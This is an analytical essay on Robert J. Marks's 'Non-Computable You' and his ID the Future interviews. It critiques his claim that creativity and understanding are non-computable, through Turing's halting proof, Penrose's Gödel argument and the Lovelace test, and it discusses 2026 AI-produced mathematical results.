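# Andrew McDiarmid's ID the Future interviews with Robert J. Marks on Non-Computable You

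## The interviews, the host and the book

*Non-Computable You: What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will* is a 2022 book by Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University in Texas. Marks argues that people can do things no computer will ever do, and that machines will therefore never create, understand or feel, however powerful they become. The book was published by the press of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank and the main organization promoting intelligent design. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains features of life and the universe; mainstream scientists reject it. Andrew McDiarmid produces and often hosts ID the Future, the Institute's podcast on intelligent design.

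Marks's standing as an engineer is independent of the Institute. He has worked on AI for more than three decades, according to Humanize's *Robert J. Marks II on the Benefits and Potential Perils*, with funding from NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research, among others. He is a Life Fellow of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and a former president of its Neural Networks Council. He also has a second career in intelligent design. He and the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski founded the Evolutionary Informatics Lab, which uses information theory to argue for design, and he directs the Institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which runs the website Mind Matters and the podcast Mind Matters News. Much of the coverage of the book comes from this circle. One of the book's editors, for example, wrote Salvo's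 review, *Siri, Am I Just a Meat Computer?*, and discloses this to readers.

McDiarmid has a background in English and teaching, and he writes for newspapers about how technology affects everyday life. He joined the Institute about 2012 and spent his first ten years there as assistant to Stephen Meyer, one of the best-known writers on intelligent design, as he recalled in ID the Future's *Robert Marks Remembers ID and Tech Pioneer Walter Bradley* (2025).

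### What "non-computable" means

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement. For example, a machine can find the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the next, keeping the larger, and repeating this with each remaining number. It doesn't need to know what the numbers are for. Every computer program consists of such steps. In ID the Future's *Bob Marks on Why AI Won’t Destroy the World, or Save It* (2024), an interview with the geologist and lawyer Casey Luskin, Marks argues that all AI is software, that all software follows algorithms, and that AI can therefore do only what an algorithm can do.

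A task is non-computable if no algorithm can do it correctly in every case, however fast the computer or large its memory. A program may still get many individual cases right. Being non-computable is a much stronger condition than being hard. Perfect play at chess is far beyond any real machine because there are too many positions to examine, but it is computable, since a machine with enough time and memory would eventually finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that non-computable tasks exist. His example was the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.

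Marks wants to class creativity, understanding and feeling as non-computable. *Non-Computable You* (Marks, 2026), a short summary of the book's thesis, compares the limits of AI with the impossibility of perpetual motion and of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. The comparison with geometry shows that he means a limit that better tools can't remove, since a better compass wouldn't help with a trisection that has been proved impossible.

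There is also a proof that the halting problem is non-algorithmic. Marks was more cautious about human abilities when he spoke to Luskin. He said that sentience, creativity, understanding and qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of a lemon) "appear to be non algorithmic", and that he was not sure about common sense. Later in the same interview he called it obvious that qualia are non-algorithmic, but he supported this with an illustration, not a proof. Much of the book's case depends on whether these abilities can be shown to be non-algorithmic.

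The thesis also applies to people. If a person does something that no algorithm can do, then a person is not a computer, and the answer to Marks's question about whether we are "meat computers" is no. In an endorsement on the website for *Non-Computable You*, Jay Richards, a writer on work and technology, credits Marks with dismantling two myths, that man is a machine and that machines will soon become men. The claims about people and machines are separable, since someone might hold that humans are more than algorithms and still expect algorithms to match nearly everything humans produce.

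### Marks on ID the Future

A search found no interview in which McDiarmid questions Marks about the book. Marks has been on the show many times, but the conversations about AI were mostly with other people, and several predate the book.

The main themes were in place by 2019. That September, in ID the Future's *Computer Engineer Bob Marks Discusses the Perils and Promise of AI* (2019), Marks argued that a program that makes a surprising move in the board game Go is still following its algorithm and has created nothing. The show notes name no host. He proposed that a program would count as creative only if its programmer could not explain its output, which is the idea behind the Lovelace test. The following month the show repeated an older interview by Robert Crowther, ID the Future's *The Dangers, Limits and Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In it, Marks used John Searle's Chinese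 Room thought experiment, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

Luskin's interview is the fullest of these. ID the Future first aired it on 19 January 2022, but in it Luskin mentions a book "coming out in October of 2021", so he and Marks evidently recorded it earlier. The occasion was Marks's chapter "Will Intelligent Machines Rise Up and Overtake Humanity?" in that book, an anthology on science and faith. Marks dismissed those who expect AI to write ever better AI as "dystopian chicken littles". He argued that writing better AI takes creativity, which is one of the things computers lack. His example of an impressive machine was Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions on the quiz show Jeopardy.

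The show repeated this interview on 17 May 2024, so listeners that spring heard Marks say that nobody had made a dent in understanding or creativity, a judgement he had formed before ChatGPT existed. The date doesn't matter if his argument is a matter of proof, but the claim that "nobody has made a dent" describes the state of the field at the time and can go out of date.

Publicity for the book itself came through radio. On 25 July 2022 the podcast carried a segment from Michael Medved's radio show as ID the Future's *AI Expert* (2022), in which Medved talked to Marks about his article on the film *Top Gun: Maverick*. Of the show's known episodes, this is the closest to an interview about the book. In the episode's full title, the film's pilots are obsolete but "You are Not". Marks also appeared on local stations. Bill Meyer, a host in Oregon, opened his interview by recalling news stories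 about a Google worker who had talked of the company's software as a kind of artificial life. Mind Matters' *Why You Are Non-Computable* (2023) reproduces that interview.

That same July Marks and McDiarmid did record a conversation for the Mind Matters podcast, but Marks was the interviewer. Mind Matters published extracts about the hold of technology companies on daily life and about the French philosopher of technology Jacques Ellul.

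McDiarmid's own interview with Marks, on 5 November 2025, was a memorial to Walter Bradley, the engineer Marks's centre is named after, who had died that summer at 81. Near the start, McDiarmid asked Marks to tell listeners what he explores on Mind Matters News, and Marks in effect summarised the book. He said most AI headlines belong in a tabloid, and compared people who write about AI from hearsay to a car buyer who kicks the tyres and admires the smell of the upholstery. He said of AI, "It'll never be spiritual, it'll never love, never have compassion or empathy." He argued that it would never understand what it was doing, since it can add 2 and 7 without knowing what either number is. He also said it would never be creative in the sense of a human "flash of genius", but added that one has to define creativity carefully before saying so.

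McDiarmid praised the centre's "chorus of voices", mentioned his own reading about technology, and moved on to Bradley. He did not ask for any of the definitions or raise any objections. Later he asked how the centre reflects Bradley's vision for "technology, ethics, and purpose". Marks replied that one can discuss science honestly without shutting God out, that people are spiritually more than "computers made out of meat", and that scientific evidence for a mind greater than the brain is starting to arrive. McDiarmid responded to the point about faith, asking why anyone would hide so large a part of life, but did not address the claim about brains. The interview is good evidence of what Marks believes, but McDiarmid was a friendly host and did not test the argument.

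### McDiarmid's own view of AI

McDiarmid set out his position at most length in an article for the news site Newsmax on 19 May 2022, which the Bradley Center reprinted on Mind Matters as *Will AI Overtake Humans?* (2022). The article argues that the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to rule, is "not going to happen". McDiarmid says futurists assume a bridge from narrow applications of AI to the general intelligence that humans have, and that "no such bridge exists". AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

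He offers little argument of his own for this. He refers readers to Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* and to George Gilder, a co-founder of the Discovery Institute, who holds that victories at Go, StarCraft II and poker show only how well machines do at carefully defined tasks. McDiarmid does not mention non-computability. His "never" is a forecast about where the technology is heading. It is easier to refute than Marks's because it would be proved wrong as soon as somebody crossed the bridge, regardless of what Turing proved.

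Most of the article is about a different danger, that people will let AI do their thinking for them. McDiarmid illustrates it with the film *WALL-E*, whose humans cruise through space in armchairs while machines choose their meals and haircuts. He sees the beginnings in digital assistants, satellite navigation and apps that manage our habits. People hand over their thinking to machines that do it well enough to be convenient, so McDiarmid has more reason to worry as AI improves. He could be right about dependence even if Marks were wrong about everything else.

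The Bradley Center republished the article in June 2023, nearly unchanged, as *AI Could Take Us Over, But Not In the Way You Might Expect* (McDiarmid, 2023). By then ChatGPT had been public for half a year. This single program could draft a letter, explain a theorem and write code, which made it at least a candidate for the missing bridge, but the article still referred to Alexa, Siri and Google Home.

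McDiarmid discussed language models with Dembski in two episodes in July 2025. In ID the Future's *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* (28 July 2025), Dembski began by admitting that he had expected the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, to remain "a problem forever" and no longer thought so. He still did not believe that these models would achieve AGI, and McDiarmid neither endorsed nor questioned that view.

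In the second episode, ID the Future's *Bill Dembski* (2025), of 30 July, McDiarmid said he feared we would "erode our own cognitive function the easier it gets", a worry already raised in 2022. Dembski called himself less pessimistic and pointed to chess, where machines that no human can beat have made human players much stronger. McDiarmid's practical advice was to treat a chatbot as one source among several and to check what it reports. He also read out, as "a powerful insight", Dembski's earlier claim that language models have no substantive connection to truth because they work only with words. Dembski promptly softened the claim McDiarmid had praised, saying he would "back off on that a bit" because the models learn from a great deal of human knowledge, much of it true, and so have some connection to truth.

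Other strong statements on McDiarmid's show came from his guests. In 2019 he interviewed Richards, who, according to Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019), rejected the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that computers will outthink us and take over. In ID the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), dated 2 September, McDiarmid only reads the introduction. The philosopher Angus Menuge then tells the hosts, Pat Flynn and Marks, that machines will never have insight or free will. But Menuge also grants that language models are no longer confined to one problem domain and can find rules that nobody programmed into them. That concession is awkward for anyone who still believes, as McDiarmid did in 2022, that narrow AI cannot lead to anything broader.

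### Why a podcast about evolution covers AI

ID the Future began carrying episodes of its sister podcast, Mind Matters News, early in 2026, and by that spring it was running two a month. In the notes to these episodes, ID the Future's producers acknowledge that Mind Matters News seldom discusses intelligent design explicitly. They justify carrying it because it regularly covers subjects they consider central to the theory: what intelligence is, where information comes from and what sets human beings apart.

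Information is the most technical of these links. Dembski defends what he calls the law of conservation of information, which holds that a search cannot produce more information than was put in beforehand. He uses it to argue that natural selection cannot have produced the information in living things. On 30 July 2025 he made the same argument to McDiarmid about language models, which he regards as essentially search algorithms, and concluded that their creativity has a fundamental limit. He therefore uses one principle against both Darwin's theory and AGI, and a reader who finds it unconvincing in biology will want a separate reason to accept it for machines.

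The idea of intelligence links the book to intelligent design only loosely. Design arguments contrast what a mind can do with what blind material processes can do, and that contrast would be less clear if a mind were an algorithm running on matter. But Dembski also told McDiarmid, on 28 July, that the designer of life on Earth could in principle be a material being, such as an alien. On that view, intelligent design could still be true if minds turned out to be computable.

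Human exceptionalism is the view that humans differ from animals and machines in kind and not only in degree. The Bradley Center's appeal to donors calls it an "enduring truth". Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who heads the Institute's work on the subject, believes that natural rights depend on it. Mind Matters' *Will AI shatter human exceptionalism?* (2019) quotes him as saying that people hold such rights merely because they are human. Because the centre begins from this conviction, it has a stake in the outcome of the argument about machines. This is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

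There is also a more worldly motive. McDiarmid complained to Dembski that Wikipedia describes intelligent design as pseudoscience, and that editors reacted within minutes when he tried to change the entry on *Expelled*, a documentary sympathetic to the movement. Both men saw chatbots as a way around such gatekeepers. McDiarmid thought it would be important to "get the arguments into the training data." Dembski answered that they were already there and that users had to draw them out with the right prompts.

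Marks's argument about computers does not depend on intelligent design. In 2005 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled that intelligent design is a religious view and not science, but the case concerned biology lessons. Luskin disputes the ruling on the show. Marks told Luskin that he first found a compelling argument for the limits of computers in the books of Roger Penrose, a mathematician and Nobel laureate in physics who has no part in the design movement. Believing in intelligent design does not require accepting Marks's argument either. Winston Ewert, an intelligent design researcher who has written a book with Marks and Dembski, disagrees with it.

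## The argument that some human abilities cannot be computed

Marks makes his central argument in the first few pages of the book. Written out as premises, it is short:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Some well-defined tasks are beyond every algorithm.
3. Creativity, understanding and sentience are not algorithmic.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have them.

The conclusion follows from the claims about computers and human abilities, without the mathematical claim. The mathematics shows only that non-algorithmic tasks exist, so it isn't absurd to suggest that creativity is another one. This matters because the mathematics is the part Marks can prove, and much of the argument's authority comes from it.

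### All computers share the same limits

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. In Marks's example of a rule, a machine in state 22 that reads a one replaces it with a zero, moves one place to the left and goes into state 15. With enough tape and time, such a machine can run any program that a supercomputer can run. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, says that it can carry out every algorithm. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because the idea of an algorithm as "a list of exact steps" is informal, but nobody has found an exception either. Marks rightly infers that today's AI can't do anything Turing's machine can't do, and neither can quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can slowly reproduce anything they calculate.

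Marks complicates this slightly in his own chapter on randomness, where he argues that no algorithm can generate a truly random number but mentions that Amazon sells quantum devices that do so for less than a hundred dollars. A computer with one of these devices does something non-algorithmic, though it still can't solve the halting problem, because random numbers don't help with that. But "no algorithm can do this" is a different claim from "no machine can do this," and the book's argument works only if the two are equivalent.

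### Turing's proof

A program that prints "hello" and stops obviously halts, and one that keeps printing "hello" for as long as two is greater than one obviously doesn't. In harder cases one can run the program and wait, but this gives an answer only if the program stops. A program that has been running for a year might run forever, or it might stop five seconds later. Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt.

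The proof needs one preliminary fact. A computer stores a program as a string of ones and zeros, so one program can serve as the input to another, or even to itself. The steps are then as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that always decides halting. Given any program and any input, H finishes its work and outputs 1 if the program would halt on that input, or 0 if it would run forever.
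2. Use H to build a new program, N. When N receives a program p, it runs H to find out what p would do with its own text as input. If H outputs 1, N goes into an endless loop. If H outputs 0, N stops.
3. Now give N its own text. N runs H on the question of whether N halts when it receives N.
4. If H outputs 1, meaning that N halts, then N goes into its endless loop and doesn't halt. H is wrong.
5. If H outputs 0, meaning that N runs forever, then N stops. H is wrong again.

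So H must give a wrong answer, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. A beginner could write the rest of N, so H must be the part that cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but some method could still be right about any particular program. If one halting checker fails on a program, another may get that program right and fail on a different one.

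### A program that looks for a counterexample

Marks uses Goldbach's conjecture to show why mathematicians would want a solution to the halting problem. The conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 7 and 3. A student could write a program that starts at 4 and tries every pair of primes that might add up to it. If some pair works, the program moves on to 6, then 8, and so on. If no pair works, it prints the number and stops.

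Each check takes a finite number of steps because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number being checked. The program as a whole halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true. Because there are infinitely many even numbers to check, running the program can disprove the conjecture but never prove it. Marks reports that the search has reached four billion billion without a counterexample. If H existed, it could determine whether the program halts, and therefore whether the conjecture is true, without any search.

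The conjecture still appears to be open. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint dated 4 December, treats it as unproved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has proved a weaker statement, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in September in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this version, the two numbers need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, so 8 (2 × 2 × 2) qualifies as well as 7. In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel proved this for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming that another famous conjecture is true. Astra's proof needs neither condition, and it has passed the proof checker Lean.

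Marks also lists the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected to the primes, among the problems that H could settle. It has since been proved with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a claimed proof on 20 November 2026. In early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude posted a proof in Lean, which was checked in under 48 hours. This doesn't contradict Turing, since a proof of one conjecture isn't a method for all programs, or Marks's account of the theorem, since he expressly leaves room for a future proof of Goldbach. But it does show that the theorem doesn't rule out using AI to prove a particular conjecture, even one on Marks's list.

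### From programs to people

Turing's theorem is about programs, so to reach a conclusion about human beings, Marks needs something that people can do and algorithms can't. The halting problem doesn't qualify, since he concedes that deciding whether an arbitrary program halts currently looks "beyond the ability of both man and machine". He describes other non-computable tasks, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever print the number three, or whether a long program is the shortest one that does its job. People have no general method for these either, and there is no proof that the abilities they do have are non-computable.

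It is also hard to see how one could prove that a human ability is non-computable. A task is non-computable only if it has infinitely many cases, because a program can always answer a finite list of questions by looking them up in a table. A person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so no record of human achievement could by itself show that somebody had done something non-computable. The proof would need an argument about what people could do given unlimited time. For compassion or the taste of a lemon, it isn't even clear what the questions and right answers would be. Marks makes a separate case for sentience, but it doesn't follow from Turing's theorem.

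In his chapter on creativity, Marks argues partly from a definition. He writes that "creativity is by definition non-algorithmic", and concludes that AI can't write ever better AI. Anyone may define the word this way, and then no computer will be creative, but it becomes an open question whether any human is creative in that sense.

Marks also argues that the scientific method isn't an algorithm. Its steps are to observe, form a hypothesis, test it, and form another if the test fails. Following the software developer Alex Altair, he says that "form a hypothesis" doesn't specify what a computer should do. That is true of the list as written, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could fill in the missing step. Altair's remark comes from an introduction to Solomonoff induction, which is a mathematical attempt to fill it in. The procedure covers every hypothesis a program could express and gives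 more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry it out in full, but computers can approximate it, which may be all that scientists do too.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The most serious support for the premise comes from Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which Marks credits with making the case that creativity is non-computable. Penrose built on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, five years before Turing's proof.

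Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, in which every proof starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules. Marks explains it with Theorem X, his name for the statement "Theorem X can't be proved in the system." If the system proved X, it would have proved something false. So if the system is consistent, X can't be proved in it, which means X is true. Marks states the result too broadly, for any system built on axioms. It holds for systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list.

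A formal system of this kind is in effect an algorithm for producing theorems. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that X is true although the system can't prove it, so the mathematician must be doing something the system doesn't do. Since the same argument works against every such system, he concluded that human mathematical understanding can't be an algorithm.

In a second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose put the argument in terms of halting, which makes it easier to check. He starts with a hypothetical program D that captures everything people can work out about which programs halt. Unlike H, D may give no answer, but it never gives a wrong one. N is built from D as before, so it waits for D's answer and then does the opposite. When N is given its own text, either answer would be false, so D gives none, and N waits forever without halting. We have just worked out that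 N never halts, and D can't, so it seems that D doesn't capture everything people can work out.

Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He accepted that every machine has such limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of them. People give wrong answers too. And a person who defeats one machine with a question designed for it hasn't defeated all machines, because another may be able to answer. For example, if we add to D the single fact that N never halts on its own text, the enlarged program can answer the question that D could not. There will still be other questions that the enlarged program can't answer, but the same may be true of people.

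The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out a different weakness in 1960, before Penrose wrote on the subject. We know that N never halts only if we know that D never gives a wrong answer. A computer can also derive that if D is always right, then N never halts. To do better than the computer, people would have to know that D is always right, and D is supposed to be the complete program for human mathematical reasoning. Nobody has seen such a program, and it might be far too complicated for anybody to check. The corresponding assumption in Gödel's version is that human reasoning is consistent, which nobody has proved. Marks's own chapter on Gödel gives some evidence against that assumption when it retells Russell's paradox, which showed that mathematicians' intuitive reasoning about sets led to contradictions.

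Penrose agreed that mathematicians make mistakes, but replied that they can recognise and correct them, as they did after Russell. He was interested in what they can establish beyond doubt when they reason carefully, and he found it incredible that this should rest on unsound principles without anyone noticing. He granted that we might be running a sound algorithm too complicated for us to understand or verify, but he thought it very unlikely that natural selection would have produced one, since our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics.

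In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also gave a version of the argument that doesn't require knowing the program. If I am some program and I know that my reasoning is sound, he argued, then I can construct a new statement of Gödel's kind and see that it is true, which contradicts the supposition that I am that program. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that claiming to know one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a program. He concluded that it is sensible to give up that claim and keep the possibility that we are programs.

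Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it, and Putnam's objection is the hardest to get around.

Penrose's argument requires people to know that their own reasoning is sound, and he has no proof that they do. None of this shows that people are algorithms. Gödel thought that his theorem left two possibilities, which Marks prints at the head of his chapter: either mathematics is too big for the human mind, or the mind is more than a machine. Marks's argument depends on the second, but he concedes that the halting problem seems to be beyond people too, which fits the first at least as well.

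Marks agrees with Penrose only in part. Penrose suspects that the non-computable ingredient is a quantum process in microtubules, tiny structures inside brain cells. Marks objects that quantum events supply only random bits, and that randomness in the neurons won't solve a maths problem or write a novel. Penrose would agree that randomness isn't enough, which is why he proposes that a future physics will reveal something in the process that is neither computable nor random. If he were right, engineers might one day build an artificial device that uses the same physics, though it wouldn't be a computer in Turing's sense.

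### "Never" and "appear to be"

Marks is much more confident in the book than these arguments justify. He writes that he has "already shown" that people have non-algorithmic capacities such as compassion and creativity, and he closes the chapter on creativity with "Never has. Never will." When he spoke to Luskin on ID the Future, he began more cautiously, with traits that "appear to be" non-algorithmic, but later said flatly that computers will never achieve creativity. Turing's and Gödel's theorems don't justify that change. The cautious wording describes the evidence so far, which a new program could change, but the claim that computers will never be creative needs a proof.

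Marks again mixed the conditional claim with the unconditional one in an interview with the radio host Bill Meyer, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing*. He told Meyer that AGI will never arrive if people do non-computable things, which is correct but leaves open whether people do such things. Elsewhere in the interview he dropped the "if" and called understanding, sentience and creativity brick walls that AI will never go through.

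Marks also told Meyer that the disagreement is ultimately ideological. He thinks a firm materialist, who believes that mathematics and physics describe everything, must expect AGI. But he had just named Penrose as an ally, and in the book he calls Penrose a materialist. Penrose's position may be mistaken, but it is coherent, so materialism doesn't settle whether the mind is computable.

### Winston Ewert's dissent

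Rejecting materialism doesn't settle the question either. Ewert, who did his graduate work with Marks at Baylor, also rejects it. He accepts the halting proof in Marks's endnotes, which comes from the book they wrote with Dembski, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about people. He explained why to Pat Flynn in *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*, a 22 August 2026 episode of Intelligent Design the Future that McDiarmid introduced.

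Ewert sets conscious experience aside to focus on problem-solving, meaning anything that comes down to answering a question. He agrees with Marks that computation alone can't produce conscious experience, and thinks Marks's case is strongest there. Many questions, including Goldbach's conjecture, can be restated as halting problems. To find out whether a conclusion follows from certain premises, for example, one can write a program that tries every possible proof and stops when it finds one that works. Ewert calls people "partial halting detectors" because they can settle a large and varied set of these problems but not all of them. One would expect the same of a very sophisticated algorithm.

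Ewert finds the same pattern in a game in which programmers try to find the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. People have found it for some very short programs but got stuck on longer ones. This looks to him like an algorithm reaching its limits. He suspects that those who disagree are comparing people with today's algorithms, when the question is whether people can outdo every algorithm that could exist. His evidence doesn't prove that the mind is an algorithm, since a non-algorithmic mind could have limits too. But his view explains the failures that Marks concedes, while Marks's view leaves them unexplained.

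Ewert then makes a further, weaker argument. He argues that an algorithm can only construct algorithms less sophisticated than itself, because it would have to know that any addition was correct, and an algorithm that could know this would already be as intelligent as the one it was building. If so, AI can approach human intelligence but never exceed it, and something greater than us, and ultimately not an algorithm, must have designed us. He describes this argument as basically his own.

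Ewert's argument may limit what an algorithm can prove about its successors, but it doesn't show that the algorithm can't produce them. For example, a simple program could add to D the fact that N never halts, and the result would decide one more case than D does. The addition is correct if D is, whether or not D can verify it. Ewert himself says that one can always extend a partial halting detector to cover more cases.

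Ewert expected AI to keep getting closer to human ability, and he thinks events since ChatGPT have confirmed this. But he does at least say what would count against his view. When Flynn asked whether a runaway series of ever smarter machines would change his mind, he said it would, though he would have bigger concerns by then.

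## The argument that machines cannot create

Creativity is easier to examine than the other abilities Marks calls non-computable, because people can look at what a program produces but cannot inspect what it feels. Marks therefore needs a definition of creativity that allows a program's output to be new, useful and unexpected without being creative.

### Surprise without creativity

In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol and made a move that experts called ingenious and unlike anything a human would do. Marks accepts that the programmers probably didn't foresee the move, but notes that AlphaGo was still playing the game they had trained it to play. He would have been impressed if it had beaten every challenger at Parcheesi, a much simpler game that nobody had trained it for. In 2019 he told ID the Future that a Go program would be creative if it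 learned chess without being programmed for it, or if it invented chess.

He gives a similar example from his own work for the US Office of Naval Research. He and a colleague, Ben Thompson, simulated a closed room in which "bullies" hunted "dweebs", and had a computer search for the rules of behaviour that would keep the dweeb swarm alive longest. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies round in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, another took over. Nobody had written self-sacrifice into the code, and the result surprised Marks. But he could explain it afterwards, because the program had compared many strategies and kept the best one, as instructed. He credits whoever chose the set of strategies to search.

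Marks argues that human creativity often arrives in a "flash of genius". Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote that the answer to one problem came to him like lightning, and that he couldn't say what connected it to what he already knew. Marks collects similar reports from Nikola Tesla, Paul McCartney and others. These reports are good evidence that people can't observe how they get some of their ideas, but much weaker evidence that no algorithm was at work, since a brain could follow an algorithm without the person being aware of it.

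### Two versions of the Lovelace test

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied a century later that machines often took him by surprise. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a test that requires more than surprise. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it, a program passes if it meets three conditions:

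1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes that the program can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The program's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced the output.

The second condition excludes lucky accidents. A passage quoted in the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* describes a hypothetical robot on a car assembly line that attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake. Some designers see in the result the beginnings of a wonderful new kind of car, but nobody would credit the robot with inventing it.

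Riedl, a computer scientist, objects that the third condition makes the test unbeatable, because anyone with the resources to build a program could also explain its output, given enough time. He thinks this is true even of programs that learn, since someone could work out which data led to the output. His replacement test drops the condition. A judge asks for, say, a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and checks whether the program has delivered it. In 2014 no story generator could pass, but today's chatbots handle such requests easily. Marks could still say that they are only doing what their designers built them to do.

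That reply depends on a looser version of the Lovelace test, which Marks uses alongside the original. He first defines creativity in terms of what the programmer can't explain, but he then says that "anything outside of what the code was programmed to do" would pass. This looser version is about what the programmer intended. His dweebs would have passed it by attacking a lone bully, because he hadn't included that among the possible strategies.

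The two versions can give different results for a neural network. Training sets the network's numbers, often billions of them, and no programmer chooses them individually. Engineers can describe the training and the arithmetic exactly but often can't say why the network gave one answer and not another. If the arithmetic counts as an explanation, no network will ever pass the original test. But many networks pass if an explanation has to give the reasons for a particular answer, including some that have only mislabelled a photograph. AlphaGo fails Marks's looser test under either definition, because it was built to play Go.

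The verdicts can also be reversed. Chatbots can play chess, although their basic training is to predict text. Playing chess goes beyond that task, so a chatbot might pass the looser test even if its designers could explain every move by pointing to games in the training data. But the designers could also describe the task more broadly. In an article on whether the language model GPT-3 had passed the Lovelace test, Mind Matters says the model's programmers intended it to "learn and generate interesting responses to queries". Almost anything worthwhile that a chatbot writes fits that description. The more general a system's purpose, the less it can do that its makers didn't intend, so the looser test becomes harder to pass as AI becomes more capable.

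### The Jacobian conjecture

Mathematics provides better test cases than games or stories, because people can check whether a result is correct and whether the problem was open.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If it is never zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that different inputs close to each other give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map can undo the entire map.

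In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample with three variables:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, but F sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). That output could have come from any of the three, so no map can undo F. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

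People chose the problem and announced the answer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with the work that led to the map. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the news on social media in one casual line, which became the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

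Marks explains surprising results as the product of a search through options that a programmer has chosen. That explanation is hard to apply here. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that 1,299 coefficients all have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. He judged brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. Fable may have searched more cleverly, using the structure of the problem to decide where to look, but mathematicians do that too.

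People have since explained much of why the counterexample works. Tao relates it to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. He still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which terms appear in the formula but not for their coefficients. None of this explains how Fable found the counterexample, which is what the original Lovelace test is about. The result is therefore a good candidate for passing the test on a demanding reading of "explain".

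### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each mentioning at most three variables. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. In August 2026 the best known method for the general problem took about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is much faster but still exponential, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online collection of open problems. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, and many other results in computer science depended on that hypothesis.

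In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, although people had built and trained the model and it could draw on decades of human research. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's result.

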